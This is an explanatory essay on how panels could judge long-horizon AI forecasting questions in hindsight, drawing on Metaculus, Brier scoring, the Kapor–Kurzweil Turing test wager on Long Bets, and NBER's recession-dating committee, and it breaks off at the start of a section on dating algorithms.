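# Designing panels that judge long-horizon AI questions in hindsight

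## Why some AI questions need judges

An adjudication panel is a group appointed to decide, after the fact, how a forecasting question came out or how good a forecast was. Most forecasting questions don't need one. Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people post probabilities for future events, once asked its users to forecast the four-week average of new US jobless claims in July 2021, and the answer, 395 thousand, came from a published series. Nobody publishes a series that would answer the question "does human-level AI exist by 2040?" It is also a long-horizon question, meaning its answer is due many years after people make their forecasts, so whoever settles it will have to apply wording chosen for an earlier state of the technology.

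It is already hard to judge whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI with something like the breadth of human ability, has arrived. In September 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, stated that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which ran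 that test, cautions that even mastering it would not prove AGI. A judge would also have to decide which system to examine. Within days of these statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and that Astra formalised and checked it.

Researchers who look at the same systems disagree about whether AGI has arrived, largely because they mean different things by the term. Musser (2026) collected several of their views in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the early large language models, which could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, would reserve the term for a system that learns and reasons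 better than people do after reading far less. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. Marcus objected in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who make such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Another benchmark result would not settle this, because somebody has to decide what the question meant and then whether the facts fit that meaning.

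### Writing, resolving and scoring a question

A forecasting question depends on its resolution criteria, the written conditions under which it counts as answered yes, no or with a given value. Metaculus describes them as "akin to a legal contract", because forecasters agree to a method of scoring when they take part. If two careful readers interpret the criteria differently, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own. Metaculus therefore encourages questions about tangible facts. It lists "When will the United States collapse?" as a poor question and the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050 as a better one. The second question is clearer, but a reader who wanted to know about collapse gets a forecast about a report instead. This mismatch can be serious for AI questions, because researchers may abandon a benchmark long before 2040, or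 master it without anyone agreeing that much has changed.

Metaculus has hosted a question similar to the 2040 one since December 2016, when Anthony (2016) posed it as *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* By late 2025 about 2,800 people had made forecasts, and the combined estimate stood at 96%. Manifold, a play-money betting site, has a version called *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, which reproduces an exam from Metaculus. Three expert interviewers spend two hours putting identical questions to the machine and to three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, and they design the questions to favour the students. A disinterested third party marks the answers blind. These criteria are about as concrete as any for human-level AI, but they still leave work for a judge, because the market's text gives no pass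 mark and takes the top 25 universities that supply the students from "some recognized list". A larger problem is that somebody has to organise the exam, and until that happens even a machine that would pass easily cannot do so.

A question's resolution is the official decision on its answer, which is used to score forecasts or settle bets. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions, and they can decline to give an answer in two ways. They resolve a question as Ambiguous when they cannot establish what happened, and they annul it when they know what happened but the criteria do not fit the facts. Nobody receives a score in either case. Both have happened to AI questions. *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (Anthony, 2018), about a contest in machine language understanding, drew 77 forecasters, and administrators resolved it as Ambiguous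 at the end of 2020. (Metaculus introduced annulment only in 2023, so earlier Ambiguous resolutions can cover either problem.) Administrators annulled *When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts*, for which the combined estimate had been August 2032. Metaculus says good criteria are harder to write for questions about the more distant future.

Once a question resolves, a standard measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Scores are averaged over many questions, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI by 2040 a probability of 70%. If the judges find that it exists, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If they find that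 it doesn't, she scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a measure that would give forecasters no reason to hedge or game the score, and squaring the error achieves this. A forecaster who believes the chance is p but reports q can expect a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern range for two outcomes. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19, whereas forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

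One outcome carries very little information about a probability. If the true chance is 70% on every question, a forecaster who says 70% will beat one who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 per question in Brier score. Luck can easily hide a margin that small, and it takes about 340 independent questions for the expected gap to reach two standard errors. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats large numbers of questions as a requirement for evaluating AI forecasters, but nobody will ever have 340 resolved questions about the arrival of human-level AI.

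### Event, probability and capability verdicts

What a panel can add depends on what its organisers ask of it. The simplest request is for an event verdict, a finding on whether or when something happened, such as whether any machine passed the two-hour exam before 2040. Even this can be hard for milestones that have supposedly been reached. Commenters on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, a review of how AI researchers' predictions had turned out, disputed whether machine translation had caught up with people who are fluent in two languages but unskilled at translation. One commenter asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they translated web pages better than the software did, and called the result "questionable anecdata". A panel would at least have had to agree on which texts to compare and who should grade them.

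A probability verdict is a finding on what probability the evidence available at the time justified. Suppose an AI company in 2026 puts the chance of a catastrophe caused by its systems before 2040 at 5%, and no catastrophe occurs. The company's Brier score is 0.0025, which looks excellent. A rival that had said 0.1% would score even better, but neither score shows whether 5% was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2026. Judges would have to assess that from what people could have known then, setting aside how things turned out.

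The third possibility is a capability verdict, which finds whether something could have been done with the technology of a given date, even if nobody did it. The Manifold market uses one if no machine passes the exam before 2030 and no state-of-the-art system fails it in 2029. The market's creator will then resolve the question to a personal credence that an existing system could pass, so the market could pay out at 80%, for example, rather than at yes or no. The creator, who has promised not to bet, is in effect a panel of one. The choice of verdict can reverse the answer. If a capable machine exists at the deadline but nobody has run the exam, the answer is no under a strict event verdict and yes under a capability verdict.

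### The AI Forecasting Resolution Council

In 2019 a small organisation called Parallel Forecast tried to offer such judgments through its AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteers with technical expertise in AI who would resolve questions for any forecasting project that applied. Terraform and Goldhaber presented the council in *AI Forecasting Infrastructure* alongside a dictionary of standard AI terms and a database of 76 questions about AI progress. The founders intended the council for four kinds of hard question.

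In the founders' example of a counterfactual question, a forecaster in 2000 predicts that by 2020 a program will be able to learn Othello to a superhuman level purely by playing against itself. She seems to have been right, since AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go this way, could very plausibly have done it. Strictly, though, she was wrong, because nobody had built a powerful Othello player of that kind. A forecaster who foresees this problem will spend her time guessing which projects people will take up instead of how fast the technology is moving, which is the more interesting question. The founders therefore rewrote the question to ask whether success would seem more than 95% likely if someone ran the experiment with the AI technology of 2020 and stated resources. Answering that requires experts to judge what the technology could do.

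Similarity questions arise when researchers move from one benchmark to another. For example, if they train new systems on a later version of the video game Dota, a judge may have to decide whether the results are comparable to those of OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2. Definition-of-terms questions are about the meaning of phrases such as "hard-coded domain knowledge", where a judge has to decide how much help from programmers a system can have and still count as learning from first principles. Judges usually answer both kinds of question as a step toward deciding whether an event happened.

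Valuation questions ask how plausible a research programme will seem to a named evaluator in three years' time, instead of specifying a series of experiments that would vindicate it. The founders recognised that forecasters may study the evaluator instead of the subject. They wanted evaluators whose views would take more effort to predict than the underlying facts, and whose judgments would track something real. It is unclear how anyone would check the first condition in advance.

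The organisers planned to start the panel with at least five members, and perhaps have twenty later, drawn from a range of organisations and research fields. Members would meet about once a quarter, decide by majority vote and not have to explain their votes. The request form required the exact wording that members would see, so that forecasters could know it too, and the organisers might add a briefing. Verdicts would go into the dictionary to guide later cases, although they would offer limited guidance without the reasons behind them.

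The founders also saw no need to cap the number of judges, because they could randomly draw a panel from the pool for each verdict. Random selection spreads the work and makes lobbying harder, but it also means chance can decide close cases. If 60% of a large pool would vote yes, a random panel of five will have a majority for no about 32% of the time.

The Council began as a beta test, with a first round planned to last about a year. It left no known public verdict, and what became of it is unclear. By 2023, other writers of AI questions also used the idea, wording some questions to resolve to a "resolution council's" best estimate, for example of the computation used in the largest training run, but they had no council to make the estimate. Metaculus now has Resolution Councils, each an individual or group with authority over a particular question. It reserves them for questions that it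 thinks could be in the top 1% on the platform by impact, and it may replace a member who is unavailable when the question is due to be resolved.

### Choices that every panel faces

Anyone who sets up a panel has to choose the judges and tell them which kind of verdict to give. The judges need an evidence file, which is the set of documents and data they will work from. For a probability verdict, they also need a cutoff date, after which new evidence doesn't count. The panel needs rules for how to combine votes, how much discretion the criteria leave, and when a judge with a personal stake must withdraw (recusal). A panel due to sit in 2040 also needs its appointing body, the person or institution that names the judges and their successors, to survive until then.

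People disagree most sharply over who should judge. Some favour a small committee bound by a test that the parties fix in advance, the arrangement Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil chose for their bet on whether a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Others would let a standing committee of experts weigh the evidence as it sees fit, which is how economists date US recessions. A third option is to poll a large panel and report the spread of its answers as the finding; the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) already polls experts on AI repeatedly. Some blockchain-based prediction markets let holders of a particular digital token vote on disputed outcomes. AI models are the newest candidates, and Bosse and colleagues have built a system in which language models write and resolve forecasting questions.

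## Fixing the test in advance: the Kapor–Kurzweil wager and Long Bets

The best time to agree on a test is before anyone knows which side its details will favour. In 2002, Kapor and Kurzweil disagreed about whether machines would soon match human intelligence, but they could both accept two hours as a fair length for an interview because neither knew what a machine of 2029 could keep up for that long. By 2029, each side will have a good idea of which length suits it. Fixing the test in advance also lets forecasters know what they are predicting. It leaves later judges almost nothing to decide, so there is little point in lobbying them, and they cannot raise the standard each time a machine meets it.

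Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, took this approach with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with hidden people and machines and tries to tell which are which. Kapor bet that no computer would pass by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. Their wager was the first on Long Bets, a public register of predictions run by the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking. Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002) gives the stakes as $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

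The agreed terms proved useful in 2014, when the organisers of an event marking sixty years since Alan Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed his test. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) that this may have made the judges more forgiving of its limited conversation. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Long Now asked whether the result was rigorous enough to settle the bet, and Kapor replied "Not at all". Kurzweil, who had more to gain from a loose test, also found the chatbot lacking and did not claim the money. He expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed.

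### The committee and the interviews

The rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) begin with a committee of three. Kurzweil or his designee takes one seat, and Kapor or his designee takes another. Those two choose a third member who can represent a "middle ground" position. If either man is unavailable and has no designee, Long Now appoints the person it thinks best represents the views he set out in an essay attached to the bet. Long Now also fills the third seat if the other two members cannot agree. Both men will be about eighty in 2029, so these fallbacks may well matter.

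The committee writes the detailed procedures, mainly to prevent cheating, and appoints three judges and three human foils, whom the judges interview alongside the computer. The judges should not know the foils personally or by reputation. The committee does not vote on whether a computer has human-level intelligence.

Kurzweil, another committee member or Long Now can call a test session before the deadline, and whoever calls it selects or provides the computer. A committee member who wants an early session has to find the money for it. Long Now need not hold more than two sessions before the final one in 2029. This test has named organisers, unlike Manifold's two-hour exam, but the rules do not specify who pays for the final session.

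Each session consists of at least three trials. In a trial, each of the three judges interviews the computer and the three foils by text chat, spending two hours with each. That comes to eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial, so a session involves at least 72 hours of interviews. The foils and the computer all try to seem human, and all may invent their life histories.

Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine, and the computer passes this part if at least two of the three judges call it human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer passes this part if its median rank is equal to or higher than the median ranks of at least two foils. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes both parts before the end of 2029. Otherwise, Kapor wins.

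### Working through one trial

Suppose that Judges A and B call the computer human, and Judge C correctly calls it a machine. The computer has fooled two judges out of three, which is enough for the human verdict. The judges rank the candidates like this:

| Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Foil 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Foil 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
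| Foil 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The computer's median of 3 is higher than the medians of Foil 2 and Foil 3, so it passes the rank test as well. Suppose Judge B swaps the ranks of the computer and Foil 2 but still believes the computer is human. The computer's ranks become 3, 2 and 1, so its median falls to 2, and Foil 2's median rises to 3. The computer now beats only Foil 3, so it fails, even though two of the three judges still think it is human.

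The rank test is usually the harder of the two. A candidate has a median rank of 1 only if at least two judges rank it last, so no more than one candidate can have that median. If a computer passes the rank test, at least two judges must therefore have ranked it above last. If every judge calls only the last-ranked candidate a machine, those two judges will have called the computer human, so it also passes the human verdict. The human verdict can change the result only when a judge suspects more than one candidate or gives labels that don't match the ranking.

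Even a perfect imitator could easily fail the rank test. If the judges could not tell the computer from the foils and ranked the four candidates at random, the computer would pass 9 times in 16, or about 56% of the time.

### What the rules leave open

The rules require at least three trials in a session but do not specify how to combine the results. Kurzweil could argue that one successful trial is enough, since the rules define a pass by a single set of votes. Kapor could reply that there would then be little reason to require three. Assuming independent trials, the perfect imitator above has about a 92% chance of passing a three-trial session if one success is enough, 59% if a majority is required and 18% if all three are required. The committee can settle this when it writes the detailed procedures. If the two sides' members disagree, the middle-ground member will probably decide, and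 will therefore have considerable discretion over a test that was supposed to be fixed in advance.

The amendment clause gives the committee further discretion. Kapor and Kurzweil can change the general rules by agreement, so each can veto any change. If either is unavailable, the power passes to the committee, which might then change the rules without the other man's consent. A change is allowed only if the rules turn out to be inconsistent with one another, unfair, infeasible, or inconsistent with "Alan Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine".

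Turing's intent offers little guidance. In his 1950 paper he described a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman, then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. He also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction was not the criterion for passing, although the organisers of the Eugene Goostman event used it as one. Turing set no time limit for the test, and Temtsin and colleagues note that in 1952 he wanted interrogators who were not experts about machines. The wager's rules do not mention expertise. Kapor's side could ask for judges who know the weaknesses of language models, arguing that only they can tell imitation from intelligence, and Kurzweil's side could object by citing Turing's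 preference for non-experts.

A more serious dispute could arise over whether the test still measures intelligence. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that three AI systems could pass a short version, and took this partly as a reason to question how well the test measures intelligence. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, go further and treat it as a test of whether a system can pass for a member of a particular social group. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, says the test was largely abandoned as a formal benchmark years ago. A committee that accepted these views could make the test harder on the grounds that the rules no longer serve Turing's intent. Kurzweil could fairly object that he bet on the test as written, and that it was written down to prevent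 this kind of change.

The definition of a human is another problem. Committee members, judges and foils must all be biological humans, as the term was understood in 2001, whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence. The rules list using an external computer as an example of enhancement. Read literally, this might exclude anyone who uses a chatbot at work. When Segersven and Henttonen recruited people in Finland for a Turing test in May 2026, 55 of the 66 who registered said they used language models.

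A ban on machine help during the interviews would be more practical, and worth enforcing. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) showed language models pairs of conversations and asked which one was between two humans. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A judge who secretly consulted a model might therefore gain an advantage. A foil who let a chatbot write their answers would probably seem less human, which would help the computer in the rankings.

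### How Long Bets settles wagers

Few wagers on Long Bets have their own committee. Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly created the service, and Wired explained at its launch in 2002 that it would keep each wager's terms public. Under the general rules, a bet runs for at least two years, each side puts up at least $200, and the bettors must publish their arguments. The odds are always even and one side must win outright, which the organisers hope will force people to be clear about the terms. If both bettors are alive when the bet falls due and agree on who won, their agreement decides the result. Otherwise Long Now decides. *Long Bets in 02010* (Rose, 2009) describes the same order in practice, with Long Now asking the bettors for their own assessment before it decides.

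The bettors donate their stakes to Long Now at the start, and the winnings go to a charity the winner has named. Long Now invests the money and keeps half the growth to run the service. As *The Million Dollar Long Bet* explains, this income also pays for judging bets in the future, so the arrangement depends on Long Now surviving as long as the bets do.

A bet is easy to settle when its terms refer to a published number. One bettor predicted that the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics would report fewer highway vehicle miles for 2010 than for 2005. The judge only had to compare two figures, and the Long Now Foundation's *Long Bets 02013 Update* (2013) lists the outcome as the first five-year decline since the Second World War. Warren Buffett bet Ted Seides of Protégé Partners that an S&P 500 index fund would outperform a selection of hedge funds over ten years from 2008. According to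 *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Seides conceded in May 2017, before the bet ended. Other terms need interpretation even though they look precise. For a bet that a "profitable" video-on-demand service would have 10,000 titles and 5 million subscribers by 2010, the outcome could depend on how a larger company divides its costs among its products.

A bet between the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker was much harder to settle. Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Covid-19 caused far more than a million casualties, but the bet excluded natural pandemics. In January 2021 most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. In their joint article *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees,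 2021), the two men explain that they agreed at once to defer the decision because they could not rule out a laboratory leak. By June they thought the bet might never be settled.

The terms named health agencies whose casualty figures would count, but this could not help determine where the virus came from. Metaculus could have resolved such a question as Ambiguous, whereas Long Bets allows only a win or a loss. Rees and Pinker avoided forcing an answer because they were both alive and on good terms. Kapor and Kurzweil have less reason to worry about this problem, because their bet depends on votes that the judges will cast at a known time and place, so no one will have to discover the deciding fact afterwards.

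### Recent Turing tests

Several AI systems have now passed some form of the Turing test, but none of the experiments below came close to the wager's conditions. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games in which an interrogator talked to a person and a program at the same time and then chose which was the person. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. LLaMa-3.1 scored 56% with the same instructions. The wager would allow such a persona, since it lets the computer make up a life story. The large difference is time, since each five-minute game covered both conversations and left about two and a half minutes per candidate, against 120 in the wager.

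Jones and Bergen later extended the games to 15 minutes. Temtsin and colleagues report that 205 people completed 396 of these longer games, and that interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of its games and LLaMa in 56%. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 scored well below that model's earlier result, but the gap could reflect the change of model as much as the extra time. LLaMa played both lengths, and its score barely changed.

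Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit and put interrogators and human contestants in separate rooms at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. The researchers also ran Turing's original game, with a man imitating a woman, and interrogators were right in only 16 of 37. By Turing's standard, the machine failed badly. The researchers concluded that claims of a pass were premature and suggested that short time limits might explain earlier successes. This is possible, but GPT-4-Turbo's games lasted only about 14 minutes on average, and the researchers found no significant link between a game's length and the interrogator's accuracy. The model also dates from 2023 and is a poor guide to what systems can do now.

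Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish experiment used longer games and a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail, because Finnish is less common in training data and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, judges correctly identified the human 17 times, chose wrongly 16 times and were undecided three times. The researchers counted this as a pass because the result did not differ significantly from chance. But a study with so few games would usually fail to distinguish judges who are right 60% of the time from judges who are guessing. The games also tested the model less thoroughly than their length suggests, because judges asked about five questions on average and had to answer another player's questions at the same time.

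The Finnish results also show how much the choice of judges could matter. Judges who relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right. Those who tested for known weaknesses of language models did better, although this result is based on a small group of questions. The wager's committee could choose judges who already know which approach works, and those judges would have two hours with each candidate to use it.

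A machine that passed these experiments could still fail the wager, even if the experiments had lasted longer. Each interrogator compared the machine with one person, so a dull or careless person could make the machine look good. The wager requires the computer to rank at least as high as two of the three human foils.

The wager was still open in late 2026, and no official session appears to have taken place. In September, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that Kurzweil was standing by his forecast of around 2029. In 2025, forecasters tended to favour him, but by very different margins. Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, stood at 85% in October. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July, and two similar markets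 listed on *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* stood at 52% and 55% in November.

Some of this gap may come from the different dates and participants. Forecasters also have to guess how the committee will behave. The creator of the 60% market specified that only a test arranged by Long Now will count, so even a trader certain that a machine could pass has to consider whom the committee will pick as judges and how many of the three trials it will require the machine to win.

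## A standing committee with discretion: how US recessions are dated

Kapor and Kurzweil fixed their test in advance. The economists who date US recessions instead agree on a concept, wait for the data and then decide whether the concept fits. The Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit institution, has worked this way since 1978. It is probably the closest existing model for a standing panel that would give event verdicts on AI.

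The usual alternative is a formula. Newspapers often define a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. In July 2022 the US figures met this definition, and some commentators announced a recession. Advisor Perspectives' *Recession Referees Reject Idea That Two GDP Drops Spell a Downturn* (2022) quoted NBER's president, James Poterba, as saying that the committee did not believe in the rule. Employment and industrial production were still growing, and the committee never declared a recession. Axios' *About that 2022 "technical recession"* (2024) reported that in September 2024 the Commerce Department revised its estimate for the second quarter of 2022 from a 0.6% annual rate of decline to 0.3% growth, so the figures no longer met the two-quarter definition.

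Frankel (2024), in *BEA revision confirms no recession in 2022*, sees this as a vindication of the committee. But a later revision could make the number negative again, so it is better evidence against the formula than for the committee. Money and Banking's *No Recession Yet* puts the average size of GDP revisions at 1.5 percentage points. Estimated growth for the third quarter of 1990, when a recession was beginning, went from +1.8% to −1.6% within two years and was +0.3% after a 2018 revision. A rule that depends on whether growth was just above or just below zero will therefore often give an answer that later revisions reverse.

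A formula can also take longer than a committee to identify a recession. Frankel gives an example in The Guardian's *The US Is Officially in Recession Thanks to The Corona Virus Crisis*. When the committee announced in December 2008 that the economy had peaked a year earlier, official GDP for the first two quarters of 2008 was still higher than at the end of 2007. Under the two-quarter rule, the committee would have had to wait another year and a half for revised figures before making the announcement.

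The main argument for discretion is that experts who meet afterwards can check which figures exist and what might have distorted them, while people who write a formula have to guess years ahead. The guess is even harder for AI, because today's benchmarks may be obsolete by 2040 and developers may have trained their systems on the answers.

### The concept, the data and the members

The committee looks for a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It considers the decline's depth, diffusion and duration. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* describes these criteria as "somewhat interchangeable". A downturn has to meet each of them to some degree, but an extreme result on one can make up for a weak result on another.

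Most of the evidence comes from six monthly series. Two measure employment, one from a survey of employers (payroll employment) and the other from a survey of households. The other four are personal income excluding government transfers, consumer spending, manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production, with dollar figures adjusted for inflation. The series have no fixed weights, and members may consider other data, but in recent decades they have relied most on personal income and payroll employment. The committee uses this evidence to identify the peak, the last month of an expansion, and the trough, the last month of a recession. It dates the quarter of each turning point separately, using GDP and other quarterly figures.

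These series often turn in different months, which Hall, in *The business cycle dating process*, calls the basic problem of dating a business cycle. In July 2003 the committee decided that a recession had ended in November 2001 because GDP was well above its earlier peak, even though payroll employment had not begun to recover. It dated the end of the next recession to June 2009, eight months before payroll employment reached its low point. A rule based on jobs alone would have given a later date in both cases. In November 2026, Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) described a continuing gap between labour-market indicators and output, with GDP growing at an annual rate of 4.2%.

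NBER's president appoints the members, who are specialists in macroeconomics and business cycles. According to NBER's *Kristin Forbes Joins Business Cycle Dating Committee*, the committee's chair and the chair of NBER's board must approve each appointment. The president can also be a member. Poterba, NBER's president, was one of the eight economists who took part in the decisions of 2020 and 2021. Robert Hall chaired the committee for 46 years, from its creation until 2024, and Valerie Ramey succeeded him. FA Magazine's *There's No U.S. Recession Until an Obscure Panel of Eggheads Says It* reported that the committee can go years without meeting during a long expansion.

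No law requires anyone to accept the committee's dates. NBER published its first set in 1929, and the Commerce Department began printing them in 1961 without endorsing them. The government still publishes no rival chronology. Conversable Economist's *The (Semi-Official) End of the Longest US Economic Expansion* (2020) calls it wise to leave the job to outsiders because declaring a recession has political consequences. Romer and Romer (2019), both committee members at the time, add in *NBER Business Cycle Dating* that a single accepted arbiter stops people from choosing dates that suit their own agendas.

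Other countries have copied the design. The Centre for Economic Policy Research founded a committee for the euro area in 2002, and the Spanish Economic Association created one in 2014. *Econometric methods for business cycle dating* (Camacho and Gadea, 2022) also lists committees in Brazil, Canada, France and Mexico.

### The two-month recession of 2020

The pandemic distorted the committee's usual data. The payroll survey counts people who are paid but not at work as employed, and this included the many workers whom employers had sent home on paid furlough. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) explains that the committee therefore also used the household survey, which does not count these workers as employed. That survey showed employment flat from December to February and then falling steeply in March.

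Both surveys cover only the week or pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and the collapse came mostly after that. The committee therefore used new claims for unemployment insurance, which it normally gives almost no weight because the monthly employment figures are more reliable. It also gave more attention than usual to consumer spending, which accounts for little of the fall in GDP in most recessions but accounted for a very large part of it in this one. The committee placed the monthly peak in February 2020.

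The committee dated the quarterly peak to the last quarter of 2019, when GDP and household employment peaked. Average payroll employment was higher in the first quarter of 2020, but the members attributed the rise to the furlough problem and disregarded it. A fixed formula with a large weight on payrolls could have put the peak a quarter later, unless whoever wrote it had foreseen mass paid furloughs and made an exception for them.

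The committee made a bolder judgment about duration. When it announced the peak in June 2020, it did not know how long the downturn would last, but it decided that the fall was so deep and widespread that it would count as a recession even if it turned out to be short. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021) then put the trough in April 2020, which made the recession two months long. The previous shortest recession, in 1980, lasted six months.

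Two months is hardly "more than a few". The full definition that Romer and Romer had quoted only six months before the June announcement contained nothing about great depth making up for a short duration. Hardly anyone objects to the result. Michaillat (2025), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, notes that unemployment rose from 3.5% to 14.8% between February and April and that a recession had undoubtedly begun. Even so, a forecaster who took the published wording literally would have lost a bet on whether the committee would declare a recession. Discretion let the committee reach a sensible answer but left forecasters somewhat unsure what the question meant.

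### Why the committee waits

NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* gives the number of months between each turning point and its announcement:

| Peak | Months to announcement | Trough | Months to announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | 12 |
| July 1981 | 6 | November 1982 | 8 |
| July 1990 | 9 | March 1991 | 21 |
| March 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | 20 |
| December 2007 | 12 | June 2009 | 15 |
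| February 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | 15 |

The committee took 4 to 12 months to announce peaks, about 7 on average, and 8 to 21 months to announce troughs, about 15 on average. It waits until it has no doubt that a turning point occurred and until statisticians have made their standard revisions to the data. Troughs take longer because the members have to be confident that any new downturn would be a separate recession and not a continuation of the old one. A recession can end before the committee announces that it began. The committee announced the July 1990 peak a month after the recession had ended.

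The committee has not changed any announced date since 1978, but that does not prove every date was right. Romer and Romer point out that NBER had not seriously considered revisions for more than 40 years. In its last review, in 1975, it moved three peaks by a month each and one trough by three months. Romer and Romer think the committee should revise its dates as new data arrive, just as statistical agencies revise GDP. For a forecasting question, though, final dates are useful because it is awkward to change a verdict after people have settled their bets.

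### Objections to the committee

A year's delay is a serious drawback for a government deciding whether to cut taxes, but it matters much less to a panel judging forecasts in hindsight. The organisers would mainly need to keep their question open long enough. If the deadline for an AI milestone were the end of 2040 and the panel worked at the committee's slowest pace so far, the answer would come in September 2042.

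Closed deliberation is harder to defend. Camacho and Gadea object that the committee's method is neither transparent nor reproducible, because it depends partly on its members' opinions. The committee publishes its reasons for each turning point, and its 2020 and 2021 announcements also list who took part. But those announcements don't include votes or dissents, so readers can't use them to tell whether a decision was unanimous or narrow, or to measure inter-rater reliability, which is how far the members would agree if each judged the case alone.

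The committee's small size makes this worse, because one or two forceful people could shape the decisions of a group of eight. All eight members in 2020 were academic economists at well-known American universities, so they may share assumptions that a wider group would question. Hall's long tenure probably helped keep the dates consistent, but it also means the committee has a very short record under other chairs.

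Romer and Romer call the definition of a recession "quite vague", since it doesn't specify how large a decline must be or how many months count as "a few". They would keep a role for judgment but want the committee to consider stating how far and how fast key figures would normally have to move. They also question the concept itself, and would prefer to define a recession as a large and rapid rise in economic slack, meaning unused workers and capacity. Judged only by falls in GDP, Japan had four possible recessions between 2012 and 2018, yet unemployment drifted down throughout. The Japanese economy normally grows so slowly that small fluctuations pushed growth below zero. This disagreement is about what a recession is, so reading the data more carefully would not settle it.

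### Dating by algorithm

An algorithm addresses the complaint about transparency, because anyone can run it on the same data and get the same dates. The best-known early algorithm, which Bry and Boschan published in 1971, searches a data series for high and low points. It requires peaks and troughs to alternate and each expansion or contraction to last a minimum time, so a single bad month doesn't count as a recession.

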